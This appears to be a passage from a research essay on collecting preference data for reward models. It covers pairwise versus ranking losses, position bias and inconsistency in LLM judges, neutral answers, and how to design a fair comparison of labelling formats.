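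The experiment could easily have missed a real difference. By our calculation from the published p-values, the two losses would typically have had to differ by about 40 percentage points to reach significance. The threshold was lowest for pressing a button (18 points) and highest for closing a door (85 points), both with rankings of five. For five equally popular options under a correct Plackett-Luce model, splitting rankings reduces accuracy only as much as losing about 8% of them, an effect too small for five runs to detect.

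A smaller experiment with the drawer shows how much the results depended on luck. The AI model ranked only one group of three images per round. With one random seed, the Plackett-Luce arm succeeded 15% of the time and the split-pair arm 100%. With another, the rates were 85% and 0%, respectively.

The two losses also did not use exactly the same rankings. Each arm produced its own images as it learned, so the AI model soon had different scenes to rank for each loss. A stricter test would train a reward model with each loss on the same fixed set of rankings, then compare the two models' scores on new items. Ouyang and colleagues' rankings of language-model responses would have suited such a test, but they describe training only on pairs taken from those rankings.

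Katkuri and colleagues report that other work on the two losses is mixed. Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting rankings into pairs worked better in experiments than using the Plackett-Luce loss on the same rankings, and needed less computation. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that when preferences are nearly certain, small changes in some comparisons can greatly alter a model's predictions for others, and that the Plackett-Luce model is less sensitive to such changes than the Bradley-Terry model.

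### AI judges and the order of responses

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge responses. Before comparing an AI judge's answers across formats, a researcher has to account for its sensitivity to the order of the responses.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested LLM judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent in 25% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Ordinary noise can't explain the last figure, because a judge that ignores the order and answers independently each time can be inconsistent in at most two thirds of cases, even if it may call a tie. Llama must often have been responding to an answer's position instead of its content.

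If the developer shuffles the order of the responses, position bias tends to shrink the gaps between their rewards. Suppose a judge picks the first response regardless of quality in 76% of cases and the better response in the rest. The better response still wins 62% of the time, so it gets the higher reward, but the estimated gap is only 0.49. If the judge picks by position in only 25% of cases, the better response wins 87.5% of the time and the gap is 1.95.

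The shrinkage is unlikely to be uniform. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six small and medium-sized judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, on two collections of texts with human scores. Position bias occurred mostly when the two texts had similar scores. This bias shrinks small gaps more than large ones, so no single multiplier can correct for it. If a judge is more biased in one format than in another, position bias could therefore look like a difference in preferences in the test that separates scale from preference.

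Position bias did not necessarily ruin the overall ranking, though. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that a judge's average position bias only weakly predicted how well its pairwise verdicts ranked the texts. Many of the errors were between texts that were nearly equal anyway.

The order in which responses are shown is harder to control for in a ranking than in a pairwise comparison. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews earlier work in which judging a whole list was more difficult than judging pairs and had stronger position bias. A researcher can show a pair in both orders, but nine responses have 362,880 possible orders. She can still balance the positions with nine lists, shifting every response one place each time, so that each response appears once in every position. But each response would keep almost the same neighbours, so she should also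 start from a different random order for each prompt.

According to the same review, both people and language models are more sensitive to superficial qualities, such as length and tone, when they compare responses directly than when they score them one at a time. InstructGPT's labellers rated responses one at a time before ranking them, so if the review is right, their rankings may have depended less on such qualities than they would have without the ratings.

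### Do an AI judge's preferences survive a larger set?

*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that adding or removing irrelevant options significantly affected the preferences of the language models it tested. A model judge's pairwise verdicts may therefore not match its choices from larger sets. The result shows that Luce's axiom fails for these models, but it doesn't rule out a single ranking distribution that could explain their answers. The models are also two years old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

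Pairwise verdicts can also conflict with one another. *LLM-RankFusion* (2024) had language models compare passages in pairs and found sets of three passages whose verdicts did not fit any ranking. Larger models typically produced fewer such sets. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that judges with more of these conflicts also changed their verdicts more when the two texts were swapped (a correlation of 0.93). Most of the conflicts it observed were therefore probably another sign of indecision between similar texts.

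Indecision is not always the whole explanation. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare 50 items on each of four topics: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The models compared all 1,225 possible pairs on each topic many times, with varied wording and with each pair shown in both orders. In the moral dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

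Chawla and colleagues found that when A beat B and B beat C, A's majority over C was smaller than the Bradley-Terry model requires. The gap was larger than sampling noise could explain, even when they held the wording and the order fixed. They propose that a model's answers come from a mixture of several consistent orderings, and such mixtures often predicted new answers better than a single ordering did.

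If they are right, formats could disagree about the winner even if each ordering is consistent, as with the three groups of curry eaters. But the models only compared pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model choosing the best of four, or ranking all 50, would draw on the same orderings in the same proportions.

The extra orderings also don't necessarily represent different values. On city populations, where only one order is correct, the best description of OLMo 3 7B had nearly five orderings, which more likely reflect different errors.

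### Forcing a model to choose

A full ranking without ties requires a strict preference between every two options. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, give reason to doubt that language models have so many strict preferences. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. When models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so even the most decisive model left more than 50 pairs without a clear preference.

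Mahajan and colleagues used the remaining answers to rank the sixteen values, then compared this ranking with one based on the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose in both tasks. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could stay neutral on the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could stay neutral in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many, because few clear choices were left.

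These orders came from pairwise answers, not direct rankings of the sixteen values, so the experiment tests whether the pairwise question should include a neutral answer. It also leaves out different pairs for different models, and the pairs that remain are not a random sample. Still, the change from 0.2 to 0.7 is large for what looks like a minor detail of the question. A researcher who lets labellers report ties in rankings but not in pairs, or the reverse, could mistake the effect of ties for an effect of ranking.

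### Why a better score is not evidence of different preferences

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared full rankings with top choices in two simulated tasks, driving a car and landing a spacecraft. After 25 questions, the reward function learned from rankings was closer to the true one than the function learned from top choices, whether each question had three options or five. Rankings of three options worked as well as choices of the best of five.

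The amount of information in each answer could explain all of this. A best-of-five choice has 5 possible answers (2.3 bits), a ranking of three has 6 (2.6 bits), and a ranking of five has 120 (6.9 bits). The same reward function generated the answers in both formats, so the advantage of rankings can't reflect a difference in preferences.

More comparisons don't always help, however. In the robot arm experiment, four five-item rankings implied 40 comparisons per round, while the separate pairs supplied four. The arms trained on separate pairs still succeeded 55% of the time on average, about as often as those trained on rankings. The extra comparisons may have been less accurate or largely redundant, or five runs may have been too few to show the benefit.

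Which responses are compared can matter as much as the format. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 items with known values and tried several ways of pairing them. A method that chose informative pairs used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. Kaufmann and colleagues kept the pairwise question but added simulated response times, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Their method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data.

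Even an accurate reward model can produce a poor language model. Zhu and colleagues prove that choosing the response with the highest estimated reward can fail, however large the data set, because the reward model may badly overestimate rare responses. Lowering the scores of responses that the data cover poorly avoids the problem. Rankings may include more responses per prompt than pairs do, so a language model trained using rankings might be better because of wider coverage.

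To find out whether labellers' preferences change with the format, a developer would have to hold all of this constant. She could randomly assign labellers either to choose the best of four responses or to rank the same four. She would then keep only the first place from each ranking and train a reward model on each group's data, using the loss that Ziegler and colleagues used. Neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues ran such an experiment, because each project collected its training data in one format. Earlier experiments that compared formats used items such as lotteries, life values and lunches, not AI responses.

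She would also need enough labellers for each format. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labellers who had supplied training data, but 69.6% of those of the group left out. With only a few labellers per format, a gap of three percentage points between formats could therefore come from differences between the labellers.

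Accuracy alone would not be enough to compare the two reward models, because a model can put responses in the right order and still get the distances between them wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure that a developer could adapt. She would take many pairs of new responses, calculate the size of the score gap for each pair under each reward model, and correlate the two sets of gaps. A difference in scale between the models wouldn't affect the correlation. For a baseline, she could train two reward models on separate halves of the data from one format, then compare formats using models trained on halves of the same size. If the correlation is lower between formats than within them, the format has probably changed what the reward model learned.
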